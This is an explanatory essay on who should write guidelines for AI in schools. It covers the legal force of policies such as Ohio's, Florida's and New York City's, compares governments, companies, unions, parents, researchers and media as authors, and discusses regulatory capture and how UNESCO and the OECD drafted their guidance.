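# Who should write the rules for AI in education? Multi-stakeholder guidelines and how they have been attempted

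## What do guidelines for AI in education cover, and how binding are they?

Guidelines for AI in education set out how schools and universities may use artificial intelligence. Most appeared after November 2022, when the US company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that can write an essay or work through a homework problem in seconds. ChatGPT is a generative AI system, meaning that it produces text, images or other content in response to a request. Pupils could use it before almost any school had a rule about it. Since then, governments, school districts, international organisations, companies and unions have all written rules or offered to write them.

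School rules still lag behind the use of AI. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of 1,017 teenagers in which 70% reported using AI for schoolwork and 35% reported not understanding their school's rules on it. In surveys of educators from the same year, 59% used AI for their work, but only 18% had received formal guidance from administrators.

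### What the documents regulate

Most of the documents cover what students and staff may do with AI, which products a school may use, and what happens to the data.

Guidelines for students commonly let the teacher decide how AI may be used on each assignment. Partovi and Yongpradit, in *AI and education*, describe a permissive setting, in which students use AI freely, a moderate one, in which they may brainstorm with it but must write the core themselves, and a restrictive one, in which they may not use it. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI in Education* (2025) takes a similar approach. Students may use AI for brainstorming or feedback but may not replace their own work with AI-generated work, and the teacher specifies what each task allows.

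Rules for staff tend to depend on whether they use AI to make decisions about children. New York City Public Schools, the largest school district in the United States, lets teachers use AI to plan lessons and do administrative work, but forbids them to use it for grading, monitoring behaviour, or deciding placement, promotion and graduation.

Product rules usually set up an approval process. New York City reviews every tool for privacy and security before a child may use it. The Florida Department of Education's new regulation, *Internet Safety Policy*, requires districts to publish a list of approved tools and bars them from deploying AI that simulates friendship with a student. Approved tools may not sell student data or use it to train commercial models, and they must keep records of student interactions for at least thirty days so that parents can see them.

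Guidelines most often cover topics that older law already addressed. Memon and colleagues coded the official guidance of 35 US states and Puerto Rico, and found that 97% of the documents mentioned data privacy and academic integrity. Half mentioned deepfakes, and 22% mentioned AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend). These figures count all mentions, including those with little detail. For example, 86% of the documents mention "personalized learning" as a use for AI, without giving an example of software that does it.

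### From principle to statute

How binding a document is depends on who must follow it and who can act when somebody breaks it. Titles such as "framework", "toolkit" or "policy" are a poor guide to this.

Statements of principle are not binding. Partovi and Yongpradit's article summarises seven principles from TeachAI, an initiative of non-profits and other organisations that publishes a toolkit for schools. They include connecting AI use to educational goals and keeping humans in charge of decisions. A school that endorses these principles and then ignores them has broken no rule, and outsiders have no remedy.

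Guidance is advice from an authority or other body that schools don't have to follow, though it can still have considerable influence in practice. Memon and colleagues describe it as a kind of "soft law", which organisations often follow because they expect it to be enforced later. This sometimes happens, as when the US Justice Department turned a set of voluntary web accessibility guidelines into a binding standard under disability law.

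A model policy is a ready-made text for a school authority, the body that runs schools and can bind them, to adopt. Anyone can write one. The advocacy group ExcelinEd offers one in *Preparing Our Schools* (2026), but it has no legal force until a state or district adopts it.

Once a school board adopts Ohio's model text, it becomes binding on the district's staff and students, and the district can act on a breach through its ordinary disciplinary procedures. The text includes very few such procedures of its own. It directs complaints to the superintendent and leaves each district to specify how it will investigate suspected misuse.

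Contracts bind only the parties to them. A teacher who signs up for ChatGPT for Teachers accepts OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* on behalf of her school, but her pupils and their parents are not parties. Disputes under the terms go to arbitration unless she opts out in time, and OpenAI caps its liability at the greater of $100 or what she paid in the previous twelve months. A legislature can require companies to make further commitments by contract. New York State's Education Law 2-d, for example, requires every company that supplies products to schools to sign an agreement on how it will handle student information. Teachers' unions have also obtained commitments from AI companies through contract riders, which add terms to an existing contract.

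Statutes and regulations bind the parties they name, which seldom include teachers. The Ohio Revised Code's *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025) required the state education department to write a model policy and every district to adopt a policy by 1 July 2026. It sets no minimum content for the district policies and states no penalty. Florida's regulation is much more demanding. *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission* (Saunders, 2026) reported that the state's Board of Education approved it in September 2026. Districts have until July 2027 to write fifteen specified requirements into their own policies, and they must also report to the state which tools they use.

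Federal law applies directly to vendors. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), usually called COPPA after the act it implements, requires online services to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The Commission, a federal consumer protection agency, enforces the rule.

A document's legal force does not always match how detailed it is. Ohio's one-page statute binds every district in the state, while Illinois's 408-page guidance is not binding. A legislature can also require schools to follow guidance. A 2026 Virginia law, listed in the Education Commission of the States' *State Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidelines* (2026), requires the state education department to issue guidance and every school board to enforce policies consistent with it.

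### Who has authority over whom

International bodies such as UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, can advise governments but cannot instruct schools. Who can instruct schools depends on the country. In a centralised system, the national ministry can settle most questions for every classroom. In France, for example, the ministry sets the curriculum and employs the teachers in state schools.

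In the United States, states mainly govern education, and many let their districts choose tools and set rules. The federal government acts mostly through privacy law, disability law and funding. It may also use funding to influence states' AI rules, since an executive order of December 2025 encourages federal agencies to assess whether they can make grants conditional on states not passing certain AI laws.

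Within a school district, the principal runs the school and the teacher sets the rules for assignments. Each level can normally tighten a binding rule from above, but none can relax it. Universities have fewer levels. They usually set their own policies, and the rule a student encounters is often the one in the lecturer's syllabus. Some legislatures still impose requirements on them. Tennessee's 2024 law requires public universities, as well as school districts, to adopt AI policies.

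Decentralisation lets districts experiment, but it also leaves small ones to work alone. New York State is not among the 35 states that Memon and colleagues studied, and GovTech's *New York Schools Need Statewide AI Guidelines* (2026), an opinion piece, warns that hundreds of local decisions could become entrenched as separate local practices. NASBE, the association of US state boards of education, similarly worries that without state leadership, choices will depend on local capacity and whatever vendors happen to offer. A ministry avoids this variation, but any mistake it makes applies everywhere.

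### One lesson, several documents

Suppose an English teacher in Ohio wants her 13-year-old students to get chatbot feedback on their essay drafts, and her district has adopted the state's model policy word for word.

International principles and state guidance discuss lessons like hers, but she may ignore them. The Ohio statute binds her district, which complied by adopting a policy, and that policy binds her. It is fairly favorable to her plan because feedback is one of the uses it names. But the district must have approved the chatbot, and must be able to provide it if the assignment requires it. She has to tell the class which uses she accepts and how to credit them. Everyone must also follow the vendor's terms of service, including age limits.

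The age limits matter most. ChatGPT for Teachers is open only to adults, so her pupils cannot have accounts. OpenAI places users aged 13 to 17 in a separate version, which its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes as support for learning outside the classroom. Neither product fits the lesson, so she needs a different tool that her district has vetted. She could paste the drafts into her own account if her school has authorised her to use it. OpenAI's student data agreement would then apply, and the school would keep control of the data and have to secure any permissions. But this would change the lesson, because the pupils would no longer use the chatbot themselves.

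COPPA, a federal privacy law, covers only children under 13, so it protects the boy who is still 12 but not most of her class. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission proposed an exception to its COPPA rule that would let schools consent in place of parents. It left the exception out of the final version to avoid a conflict with expected changes to FERPA, the federal law on education records. The commission continues to enforce COPPA in schools under its existing guidance.

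The rules depend on where she teaches. In New York City she could not run the lesson, because a temporary ban covers generative AI that students use themselves, up to eighth grade. In Florida, once the new policies are in force, she would need a parent's opt-in for each child and a comparable exercise without AI for children whose parents had not opted in.

All of these texts leave several questions open. One is whether the feedback is good. New York City Public Schools concedes that its review does not yet cover bias or instructional effectiveness, and Florida requires vendors to disclose any independent evaluations, but the lack of one cannot by itself block approval. Another is where feedback ends and ghostwriting begins. If the chatbot rewrites a weak opening sentence and the pupil keeps the new version, two principles in Ohio's text support opposite answers, and the teacher has to decide.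 Ohio's text also doesn't tell her what to do when a parent refuses. It promises parents information and chances to give feedback but doesn't mention any right to opt out.

### What "multi-stakeholder" can mean

People who call a drafting process "multi-stakeholder" mean that several affected groups took part in it. The part may be very small.

Consultation, in which an authority collects views and then decides alone, is one of the weaker forms of stakeholder involvement. New York City surveyed the public in spring 2026 before it wrote its current policy. The Federal Trade Commission received 279 distinct comments on its 2024 proposal and answered many of them in print, which is more than most school districts do. However, it was free to reject the comments and often did.

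A seat on a drafting group gives more influence, because members see the wording while it can still change. California used a workgroup for its model policy. Ohio convened a coalition of educators, businesses, non-profits and state officials, whose recommendations informed the department's text. That text proposes a standing workgroup in each district with teachers, students, board members and local businesses, but does not list parents as members. Of the 36 documents that Memon and colleagues studied, 15 name teachers as contributors, five name students and none names parents. Fourteen credit nobody, so the true numbers may be higher, but the figures offer little evidence that families were much involved in the drafting.

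Very few of the people affected by these rules vote on the text. In Ohio's scheme, the workgroup advises the elected school board, which adopts the rules, so the board members in the workgroup have a vote that its teachers and students lack.

Negotiation is the strongest form because a party can refuse to sign. Unions are used to negotiating, and collective agreements already limit what a school authority can do with AI. A 2026 New York measure bars school districts from using AI systems in ways that affect employees' rights under such an agreement.

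### From the first bans to official guidance

New York City restricted ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023, about five weeks after its release. A spokesperson for the city's education department cited harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the content, in a statement that Fox News later reprinted. Education Week (2023) reported that other large districts, including Los Angeles, also blocked the site.

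"Ban" slightly overstates what New York did. Banks (2023), then the schools chancellor, explained in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that the district put the site on a restricted list alongside YouTube and Netflix, and that schools could request access. Officials were already reconsidering in February, when City & State's *After banning ChatGPT, NYC Schools consider how to use it* (2023) reported that they were looking for the right "guardrails". Banks announced the reversal on 18 May, blaming "knee-jerk fear" for the initial response. Klein (2023) reported in *180 Degree Turn* that the district announced an AI Policy Lab in October to guide its approach.

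Official guidance was scarce in 2023. A UNESCO survey of more than 450 schools and universities found that fewer than 10% had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI. Oregon published the first US state guidance in August 2023, and California followed in September. They were still the only two states with guidance in November, according to Axios' *How states are guiding schools to think about AI* (2023).

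State guidance then spread quickly. North Carolina and Washington published theirs in January 2024. Ballotpedia's *AI guidance issued by state departments of education* counted 27 states with guidance by August 2025 and 35 a year later. Over the same period, legislatures in Tennessee, Ohio, Idaho and Virginia began to require local policies. New York City returned to restriction on 2 September 2026, when it announced the moratorium for its younger pupils, a little over three years after lifting the first ban (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*).

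## Which bodies could write the guidelines, and what is the case for each?

Each body that has offered to write rules for AI in schools has an obvious qualification and an obvious flaw. Companies understand the products, but they also sell them. Ministries can enforce rules, but they often know little about the software. Five tests make the comparison more systematic:

- Knowledge of classrooms: the author can foresee what a rule will do to a lesson with thirty children in it.
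- Knowledge of the technology: the author knows what the products do now and how they fail.
- Accountability: the people who live under the rules can question the author and, if necessary, replace it.
- Independence from sales: the author doesn't earn money when schools buy AI, or depend on somebody who does.
- Power: the author can make schools, and the vendors that supply them, comply.

All of these bodies are limited in practice by how quickly they can revise their guidelines. David Monis-Weston, who works on education technology ("ed tech") at the non-profit Purposeful Ventures, gave evidence in July 2026 to the House of Commons Education Committee's *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education* (2026). He told MPs that a year and a half earlier one could confidently have said language models were bad at maths, but that the latest ones were exceptionally good at it. A guideline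 from early 2025 that warned teachers about chatbots' arithmetic would already have needed rewriting.

The tests reflect two reasons for obeying a rule, which Scharpf (1998) distinguishes in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*. A rule has input legitimacy if it expresses the preferences of the people who must follow it, and output legitimacy if it solves their problems and serves their common interest. Scharpf was writing about national governments and European integration, but the distinction also applies to schools. Accountability concerns input legitimacy, while the other tests mostly concern output legitimacy. A parent could reasonably object to an excellent policy if nobody had consulted her, or to a useless one that she had helped write.

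### Governments

Governments are more accountable and powerful than the other candidates, because voters can remove them and they can compel schools and companies to act. Scharpf notes that unions, professional bodies and similar associations rely mainly on their members' voluntary compliance, and have to fall back on the state's laws when that fails. So a public authority usually has to adopt the guidelines before they bind a school, whoever drafts them.

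Williamson, Molnar and Boninger (2024) argue in *Time for a Pause* that public education is essential to democratic life, so the public must be able to direct it through transparent democratic institutions. They want each US state to set up an independent government body to review the teaching methods and programming of every digital product before a school uses it, and periodically afterwards.

But officials don't always know what they are buying. In 2024 it emerged that most members of San Diego's school board had signed a curriculum contract without knowing that it included an AI grading tool, according to CalMatters' *AI images scandalized a California elementary school*. A national government can make a much bigger mistake. *Beyond Capture*, from the campaign newsletter reclaimchildhoodmedia, describes how South Korea introduced AI textbooks in which teachers found factual errors, along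 with monitoring screens that took more time than ordinary teaching. A parents' petition against the textbooks gathered 56,605 signatures. By August 2025 the National Assembly had stripped them of their official status, after the state and publishers had together invested more than $1.4 billion.

Governments can acquire the knowledge they lack. Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body in England that gives its products away, built its own lesson-planning tool, Aila. Oak's interim chief executive, John Roberts, told the House of Commons Education Committee that staff had studied the multiple-choice questions that AI produced. The correct answer was frequently the longest one, so pupils could guess it, and Oak wrote benchmarks to catch such faults. This work required detailed knowledge of both teaching and software. A small school district could not do it alone, but a state or ministry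 could do it on the district's behalf. The Korean episode also counts partly in governments' favour, because voters and legislators reversed the policy, although only after the money had been spent.

### International organisations

The case for having a global body write the guidelines is mainly about inequality. UNESCO's *AI and the future of education*, an anthology, starts from the fact that a third of humanity is offline, while access to the most advanced models depends on having a subscription, infrastructure and the right language. These disparities also affect whose knowledge and values dominate the systems. Ministries in rich countries have little reason to worry about this when they write rules for their own schools. A global draft can also save time for ministries in poor countries, which may have few specialists.

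However, international organisations work far from classrooms, and parents cannot vote them out. They may also pass on the views of industry. *The ex-machination of teacher education*, a 2026 critique, places recent texts from intergovernmental organisations in a longer history of corporate influence, and argues that these texts are meant to turn teachers into "techno-pedagogues" and "ethical gatekeepers". If so, teachers could be held responsible for the ethics of products they did not choose.

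Defenders can reply that advice needs no mandate, because a government is free to reject it and takes responsibility for whatever it adopts. This is convincing for a ministry with enough staff to rewrite the draft, but less so for the ministries that most need the help, which adopt the text as it stands.

### AI and education-technology companies

*Guidelines for the Safe and Responsible Use of AI in Ed Tech* (Benner, Hensley and Garg, 2026) credits companies with an "intimate understanding" of the tools they develop. One of its examples is Rising Academies, which runs a maths tutor called Rori over WhatsApp in more than 90 schools across Africa. Rising Academies had to plan for strangers' messages reaching pupils whose phone numbers might previously have belonged to somebody else, a risk that an official drafting rules for chatbots would probably not have thought of.

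Companies can also act faster than any legislature. In December 2025 a teacher in Los Angeles asked fourth graders to draw or generate a cover for a book report on Pippi Longstocking, a Swedish children's book. One girl typed an accurate description of the heroine into Adobe Express for Education, and it produced sexualised images of women in lingerie. Adobe told CalMatters that it had rolled out changes within 24 hours of hearing about the problem.

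Education scholars object to giving companies a leading role mainly on grounds of money and competence. Williamson and colleagues complain that educators have to trust people who lack educational expertise and stand to profit when schools use AI. They expect investors' interests to narrow the range of applications that schools see. Neil Selwyn, a professor at Monash University who has studied education and technology since 1995, told the House of Commons Education Committee that corporations had gained more say in what happens in schools. He added that technology for special educational needs attracts little funding because it is not very profitable. Roberts, who favours working with companies, agreed that assistive technology is often not commercially viable. If vendors wrote the guidelines, they might therefore unintentionally give little attention to the needs of disabled pupils.

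Companies can also influence guidelines well before anyone starts drafting them. In *Big tech AI marketing rewrites the future of education*, Buckler, a London head of geography who also leads on ed tech, warns that companies package persuasion as "research" reports and success stories, which then shape school decisions and policy. A commentary in Government Technology expresses doubt that AI companies will give honest advice on when not to use AI in the classroom. This seems to me the most serious difficulty, because such advice is among the most useful a guideline can contain, and vendors have the least reason to write it.

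Vendors also have gaps in their knowledge. Many products run on another company's model, which the vendor may be unable to inspect. Mote testified to the US Senate that the vast majority of software sold as ed tech is not purpose-built for education. In the Los Angeles case, a parent raised the alarm, and Adobe's vice-president for education did not answer questions about how the company had vetted the tool.

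Defenders of industry participation have several answers. Benner and colleagues leave the law to policymakers and ask companies to build safety into their products and design them with teachers, students and families. Roberts described a British government programme he helps to run, which is designing AI tutors with eight providers. He argued that because the technology changes so fast, officials have to be involved in the design to learn what to regulate. His example was *Romeo and Juliet*, a standard school text that ends in a double suicide. Neither a curriculum expert nor an engineer can decide alone when a pupil's conversation with a chatbot about the ending becomes a safeguarding matter.

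A more combative answer is that everybody has an interest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, counts primary and higher education among the entrenched groups whose economic interests AI seems poised to challenge. If self-interest disqualified companies, it would disqualify schools too. This is partly right, but the conflicts differ in kind. A vendor usually gains when its product is used more, and how much pupils should use AI is one of the main things the guidelines have to decide. Roberts's argument is stronger, but it only supports including companies in the process, not putting them in charge of the writing.

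Selwyn is not asking schools to reject the technology. He told MPs that he feared a swing "all the way back to nothing", and in a blog post he called for people to think about AI in education "differently – not dismissively".

### Teachers and their unions

Teachers know how much work a rule creates in practice. Benner and colleagues want teachers to review and edit AI feedback on essays before students see it, but a teacher with 120 essays may find this slower than marking them herself. Selwyn told the House of Commons Education Committee that teachers in his current research in Australia put in a huge amount of hidden work to fit AI-generated material to their classes. He compared classroom AI tutors to supermarket self-checkouts, where staff run around to make the system look automatic.

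Unions can turn such knowledge into demands, and they have negotiators and can refuse to sign agreements. Some have already used these powers to win binding terms from AI companies. *AI in schools and colleges* sets out what Britain's National Education Union (NEU) considers necessary: technology designed around educational values, autonomy for teachers over how to use it, and time for professional development.

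These conditions would probably help pupils as well as staff. But a union works for its members, whose interests can conflict with those of pupils. If a tool taught fractions well and allowed a school to employ fewer teachers, a union would have good reason to oppose it even though some pupils would have good reason to want it. Unions may also depend on the companies they bargain with. The Independent reported that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are giving the American Federation of Teachers millions of dollars for AI training, which gives the companies a foothold in schools.

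Another problem with choosing individual teachers to sit on a committee is that those who volunteer to talk about AI are often unusual. Selwyn described a "very noisy" minority of enthusiasts among the teachers he studies, while the vast majority were not using the tools as the enthusiasts did. Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson (2026), in *Teacher-led issue networks in Swedish ed-tech policymaking*, interviewed 13 prominent AI advocates in Sweden, a network that included current and former teachers. Without clear government leadership, these advocates were trying to shape policy themselves. They hoped for educational and social change but largely valued AI in familiar corporate terms such as efficiency.

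Unions have an advantage over a hand-picked panel because their members can elect the people who speak for them. Union negotiators still have a conflict of interest, but it is easy to see because the other participants know whom they represent.

### Students and parents

Students will live with the consequences the longest, and most are too young to vote for the officials who decide. Their parents can notice problems that nobody else does. After the Pippi Longstocking homework, other Los Angeles parents reproduced similar images on school-issued laptops, and within days a parents' group told the school board it opposed further use of the software.

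Parents and pupils also raise subjects that other guideline writers would rather avoid. In research published by the UK government, they asked for strict age restrictions on direct interaction with AI. They also wanted technology companies to share some of their profits with the education system, which a vendor would be unlikely to propose in its own draft. They accepted that companies would need incentives to develop better tools.

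However, it is hard to say who speaks for parents. Fortune (2026) reported on a coalition of parents, educators and mental health experts that wanted a pause, followed by a permanent ban on any product that failed safety testing. The families in the British research wanted limits and better tools. Students disagree as well. MPs who visited Estonia, where the government promotes AI in schools, learned that some students refuse to use it.

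The parents who turn up may also be the ones with free evenings. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes the same problem in Model Cities, a US programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods. The residents involved tended to come from the upwardly mobile working class, so their consent was weak evidence of what the unemployed or the young thought. Organisers can reduce this bias by paying people to attend and recruiting beyond the usual volunteers. Parents can also overcome a lack of technical knowledge if they have money to hire their own adviser, but few drafting processes provide any.

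### Researchers

The case for including researchers is that they can check whether claims made by the other bodies writing the guidelines are true. The EDDS Institute's *Written evidence* to the Commons inquiry draws on independent audits of ten ed-tech platforms. It argues that governance currently relies on paperwork that does not test whether a system is safe in real use, and calls for independent audits of how products behave.

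Whether AI helps children learn is harder to establish. Selwyn told the House of Commons Education Committee that scholars had spent 30 or 40 years looking for proof that technology enhances or hinders learning, and that its effect was almost impossible to isolate. Small studies succeed in one setting and do not scale up. Monis-Weston said that many promising early studies of AI tutors had included only the children who used the tool properly, who naturally did well. If drafters waited for conclusive research, several generations of software would pass before they wrote any guidelines.

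Researchers are not always independent either. Williamson and colleagues find that studies of AI in education tend to lack independence and scale, while public and private funders are paying generously for more of them. Rose Luckin, a professor emerita at University College London who also testified, runs a consultancy that advises the education sector on AI. She declared this at the start, and it does not make her evidence wrong.

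Researchers can reply that some useful rules can be written long before anyone knows how a product affects exam results, because an audit can show that it leaks data or produces sexual images. Their ability to run such audits makes researchers good reviewers of other people's drafts. As lead authors, however, they would have no mandate, and they often could not tell parents how a product affects exam results, which is what parents most want to know.

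### Media organisations

News organisations contribute most obviously by publicising failures. CalMatters did this for schools when it reported on the Los Angeles images and asked critics whether California's guidance could have prevented them. The Tobin Project, which sponsored a book on how special interests influence regulation, counts the media among the defences against that influence.

Media organisations can take part more directly too. Editors have long experience in checking sources and labelling altered images, skills that schools now have to teach. *Written evidence* by Tollon and Wieczorek to the same inquiry describes a £15.9 million research programme on responsible AI that partners with the BBC.

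Media organisations have a mixed record, though, and the weakest claim of all the candidates to lead. Williamson and colleagues blame uncritical reporting and industry marketing for obscuring the immediate dangers of AI in 2023. Arnstein lists the news media among the most frequent tools of one-way communication, in which officials inform citizens without listening to them. A newspaper that helps to write a policy also has to report on its own work afterwards. A broadcaster could let its education staff advise while its newsroom stayed out of the drafting, but the separation would need to be strict and the contribution would be narrow.

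The ratings below are rough, and a particular body may do better or worse than its group.

| Body | Classrooms | Technology | Accountability | Independence from sales | Power | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Partial | Partial | Strong | Usually strong | Strong | Slow |
| International organisations | Weak | Partial | Weak | Usually strong | Advice only | Slow |
| Companies | Partial | Strong | Weak | None | Over their own products | Fast |
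| Teachers and unions | Strong | Weak | To members | Usually strong | Through bargaining | Moderate |
| Students and parents | Partial | Weak | Depends on how they are chosen | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
| Researchers | Partial | Strong | Weak | Depends on funding | Weak | Slow |
| Media organisations | Weak | Partial | Weak | Usually strong | Publicity only | Fast |

### The argument for writing the rules together

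No row of the table is strong throughout, which suggests an argument for joint authorship:

1. A good author knows classrooms, knows the technology, answers to the people affected, has nothing to sell and can make the rules stick.
2. No single body meets all of these conditions.
3. What one body lacks, another can supply.
4. When the bodies draft together, the text gains the strengths of each.
5. Therefore they should draft together.

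No single body qualifies to write the guidelines today, but that could change. The independent state reviewer that Williamson and colleagues propose could employ former teachers and engineers, and might pass most of the tests without involving vendors.

The claim that the bodies have complementary strengths is also only partly true. Many bodies know something about classrooms, but detailed knowledge of the products is mostly limited to the companies and a few researchers. Georgetown Law's *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* describes how regulators can struggle to judge whether a proposed solution benefits the public when an industry monopolises technical expertise. A committee of twelve with one vendor on it may depend on that vendor for all its information about what the software can do.

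The fourth premise is the weakest, because a committee can pool its members' knowledge but not their independence or power. One member who understands a chatbot can explain it to the rest. But adding a parent to the committee doesn't make a vendor on it less interested in sales, and if the vendor has enough influence, the whole committee loses its independence. The committee's power still comes from the authority that adopts its text.

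### When one partner has more money or information

Scholars of regulation call the main danger "capture", the shaping of rules to suit the organisations they should restrain. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a stricter definition from Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the Tobin Project's book. Under this definition, the industry must intentionally direct regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, and do so consistently or repeatedly. *Brainrot*, a 2026 paper on AI risks, uses a broader definition that includes capture by other special interests, and notes that think tanks, campaign groups and academics also try to shape AI policy.

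AI seems a likely setting for regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 legal analysis, identifies three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulator, and concentrated resources. All three apply to a school board negotiating with one of the world's richest companies. The analysis also draws on an older argument that a scattered public cannot match a wealthy industry's political pressure, because informing and organising people is expensive.

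Companies can capture a rule-making body without anyone behaving corruptly. *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, a 2023 ethnographic study of digital trade rules, found that lobbyists could change what officials took the public interest to be. The belief that AI is inevitable may have a similar effect in schools. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept minors from using some chatbots, arguing that such limits could not prepare young people for a future full of AI. Charles Logan, a former teacher who now works at a responsible technology laboratory at Northwestern University, told CalMatters that the state's guidance should let parents refuse AI. Newsom may be right, and he may have reached his view without any company's help. But a committee that shares his view will spend most of its meetings discussing how schools should use AI, and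 very few discussing whether they should use it.

Capture is easy to allege and hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, give the example of Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who in 1892 advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the industry's new regulator. Olney predicted that the commission would see things more the railroads' way as it got older. Writers have cited his letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only that one interested observer expected it. Similarly, AI companies' payments for union training are a good reason to look for influence on the union's positions, but they do not demonstrate any. To prove capture, one would need to see successive drafts, know who asked for each change, and have grounds to think the changes were bad for pupils.

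Published drafts would therefore help both the accusers and the accused. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput" to Scharpf's input and output legitimacy. Throughput is the accountability, transparency and openness of the process between the two. A joint committee that meets in private and releases only its final text does poorly on throughput, however varied its membership.

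### How much power participants really get

Arnstein's article is the classic account of participation that changes nothing. She arranged the forms of participation as a ladder with eight rungs. Manipulation and therapy, at the bottom, give citizens no real part. Informing, consultation and placation are "tokenism", because citizens can hear and speak but cannot make anyone listen. Only partnership, delegated power and citizen control give them a share in the decision.

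Much multi-stakeholder work on AI in schools sits in the middle of this ladder. A public survey is consultation. An advisory workgroup like those in Ohio's model policy is closest to placation, because the elected board still makes the decision. A union that can refuse to sign counts as partnership.

Arnstein also saw how consultation can mislead the people who run it. Surveys in poor neighbourhoods repeatedly found that mothers most wanted small playgrounds. The mothers had asked for something modest because they thought they might get it, and nobody had told them that free health insurance was an option. A district that asks parents which AI tools they prefer could be misled in the same way if the parents don't know that a near ban up to age 13 is also possible. Norway has announced one, as Selwyn told MPs.

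Her best example of partnership comes from Philadelphia. The city asked community leaders to endorse an application of more than 400 pages that they had not helped to write. The leaders threatened to protest, won time to review it, and replaced the section on citizen participation with their own. The residents' organisation got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee. It also received more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and organisers and $7 a meeting for its leaders. No plan could go to the city council until the organisation had reviewed it and negotiated any differences.

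Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so only after angry demands. The budget is probably the most instructive part for schools, because a parents' group that could pay an engineer to test a chatbot would no longer have to rely on the vendor's account of how it behaves.

Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder simplifies, since neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc and real programmes might need 150 rungs. It also fits companies badly, because she designed it for a contest between powerful officials and powerless residents. A vendor and a parent with identical advisory seats are on the same rung, even if the vendor also employs lobbyists.

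### Agreement and responsibility

Even equal partners may write a poor text. Scharpf sees a strong input argument for consensus, because people who have consented to a rule can hardly complain about it. On the output side, however, the search for agreement may block any effective solution when interests conflict. For example, a union and a vendor that must both approve a paragraph on automated grading may settle on "appropriate human oversight", which each can interpret as it likes. Majority voting avoids the deadlock, but then the result depends on who allocated the seats, and even in Philadelphia the residents needed one more vote to win.

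Shared authorship can also make it hard to tell who is at fault. After the Los Angeles incident, the district said it was working with Adobe on the problem, and Adobe said it had made changes. A former state official pointed to California's guidance, which 50 teachers, administrators and experts had helped revise, and its passages on considering potential harms and involving families. Each response was reasonable, but together they left open who should have tested the image generator before a teacher assigned it to fourth graders.

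One remedy is to have one group contribute to the text and another take responsibility for it. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, cite Scharpf's observation that democracies justifiably delegate many tasks, including central banking and technical administration. An elected school board could likewise ask a mixed panel to draft its AI rules, publish who proposed each clause, and adopt the text in its own name. Parents who disliked the rules would then know whom to vote against.

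## How have international organisations written guidance for governments?

International organisations can only advise governments on AI in education, so one body drafts the text and another takes responsibility for it. The four that have done most of this work chose very different authors. UNESCO relied on specialists. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly wealthy member countries, wrote with teachers' unions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up a working group that included vendors. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, has given governments the votes and wants a legal instrument instead of more advice.

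### A text by specialists, for ministers

More than 40 ministers attended a UNESCO meeting on generative AI in May 2023, where they compared policies and considered a UNESCO roadmap, according to Media & Learning's *UNESCO promises policy guidelines on AI and Education*. On 7 September, UNESCO published *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research*, written by Fengchun Miao, a UNESCO official, and Wayne Holmes, a researcher at University College London. UNESCO's announcement, which the online library GCED Clearinghouse reproduces, presents the guidance as a response to the ministers' concerns and a sequel to the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Member states had voted for the Recommendation, but UNESCO published the guidance without a vote.

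The guidance assigns most of the work to governments and sets out seven steps for them. According to *UNESCO urges governments to regulate generative AI in the classroom*, the steps include adopting data protection rules like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), coordinating policy across ministries, adapting copyright law and studying the long-term effects on learning and research.

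The proposed minimum age made headlines. UNESCO's announcement said that the guidance "sets" a limit of 13 for using AI tools in the classroom, while UN News' *UNESCO calls for regulations on AI use in schools* reported, more accurately, that governments should consider one. The Washington Examiner's *UNESCO recommends age limit of 13 for classroom artificial intelligence use* noted that 13 was also ChatGPT's limit and the threshold in COPPA, the US children's privacy law. Ministries that copy the number should know that COPPA's threshold concerns data collection, not the age at which children can learn from a chatbot.

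UNESCO wants vendors to take responsibility for ethical practice and for preventing disinformation and hate speech, according to TRT World's *UNESCO seeks regulation for GenAI use in education to protect data privacy* (2023). It also wants schools and universities to validate the tools they use, but UNESCO acknowledged that most countries had no national rules on generative AI. Without them, institutions were "largely unprepared to validate the tools", according to a summary published by Malta's digital regulator, MDIA's *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*.

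UNESCO has since shifted its focus from regulation to what students and teachers should know about AI. In September 2024 it issued a competency framework for each group, which ministries can use when they revise curricula and training. Its 2025 anthology of essays on AI and the future of education contains no rules.

### Officials and unions write together

The OECD Secretariat and Education International, the world federation of teachers' unions, jointly wrote *Opportunities, guidelines and guardrails for effective and equitable use of AI* (2023). They wrote the first version for the 2023 International Summit of the Teaching Profession, a meeting of education ministers and union leaders. After consultations with countries, experts and other stakeholders, the OECD published the revised text as a chapter of its *Digital Education Outlook 2023*. The text sets out the two organisations' own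 positions. They call it a discussion paper and offer it as a starting point for talks between education authorities and the profession, so it does not commit the OECD's member governments or Education International's member unions.

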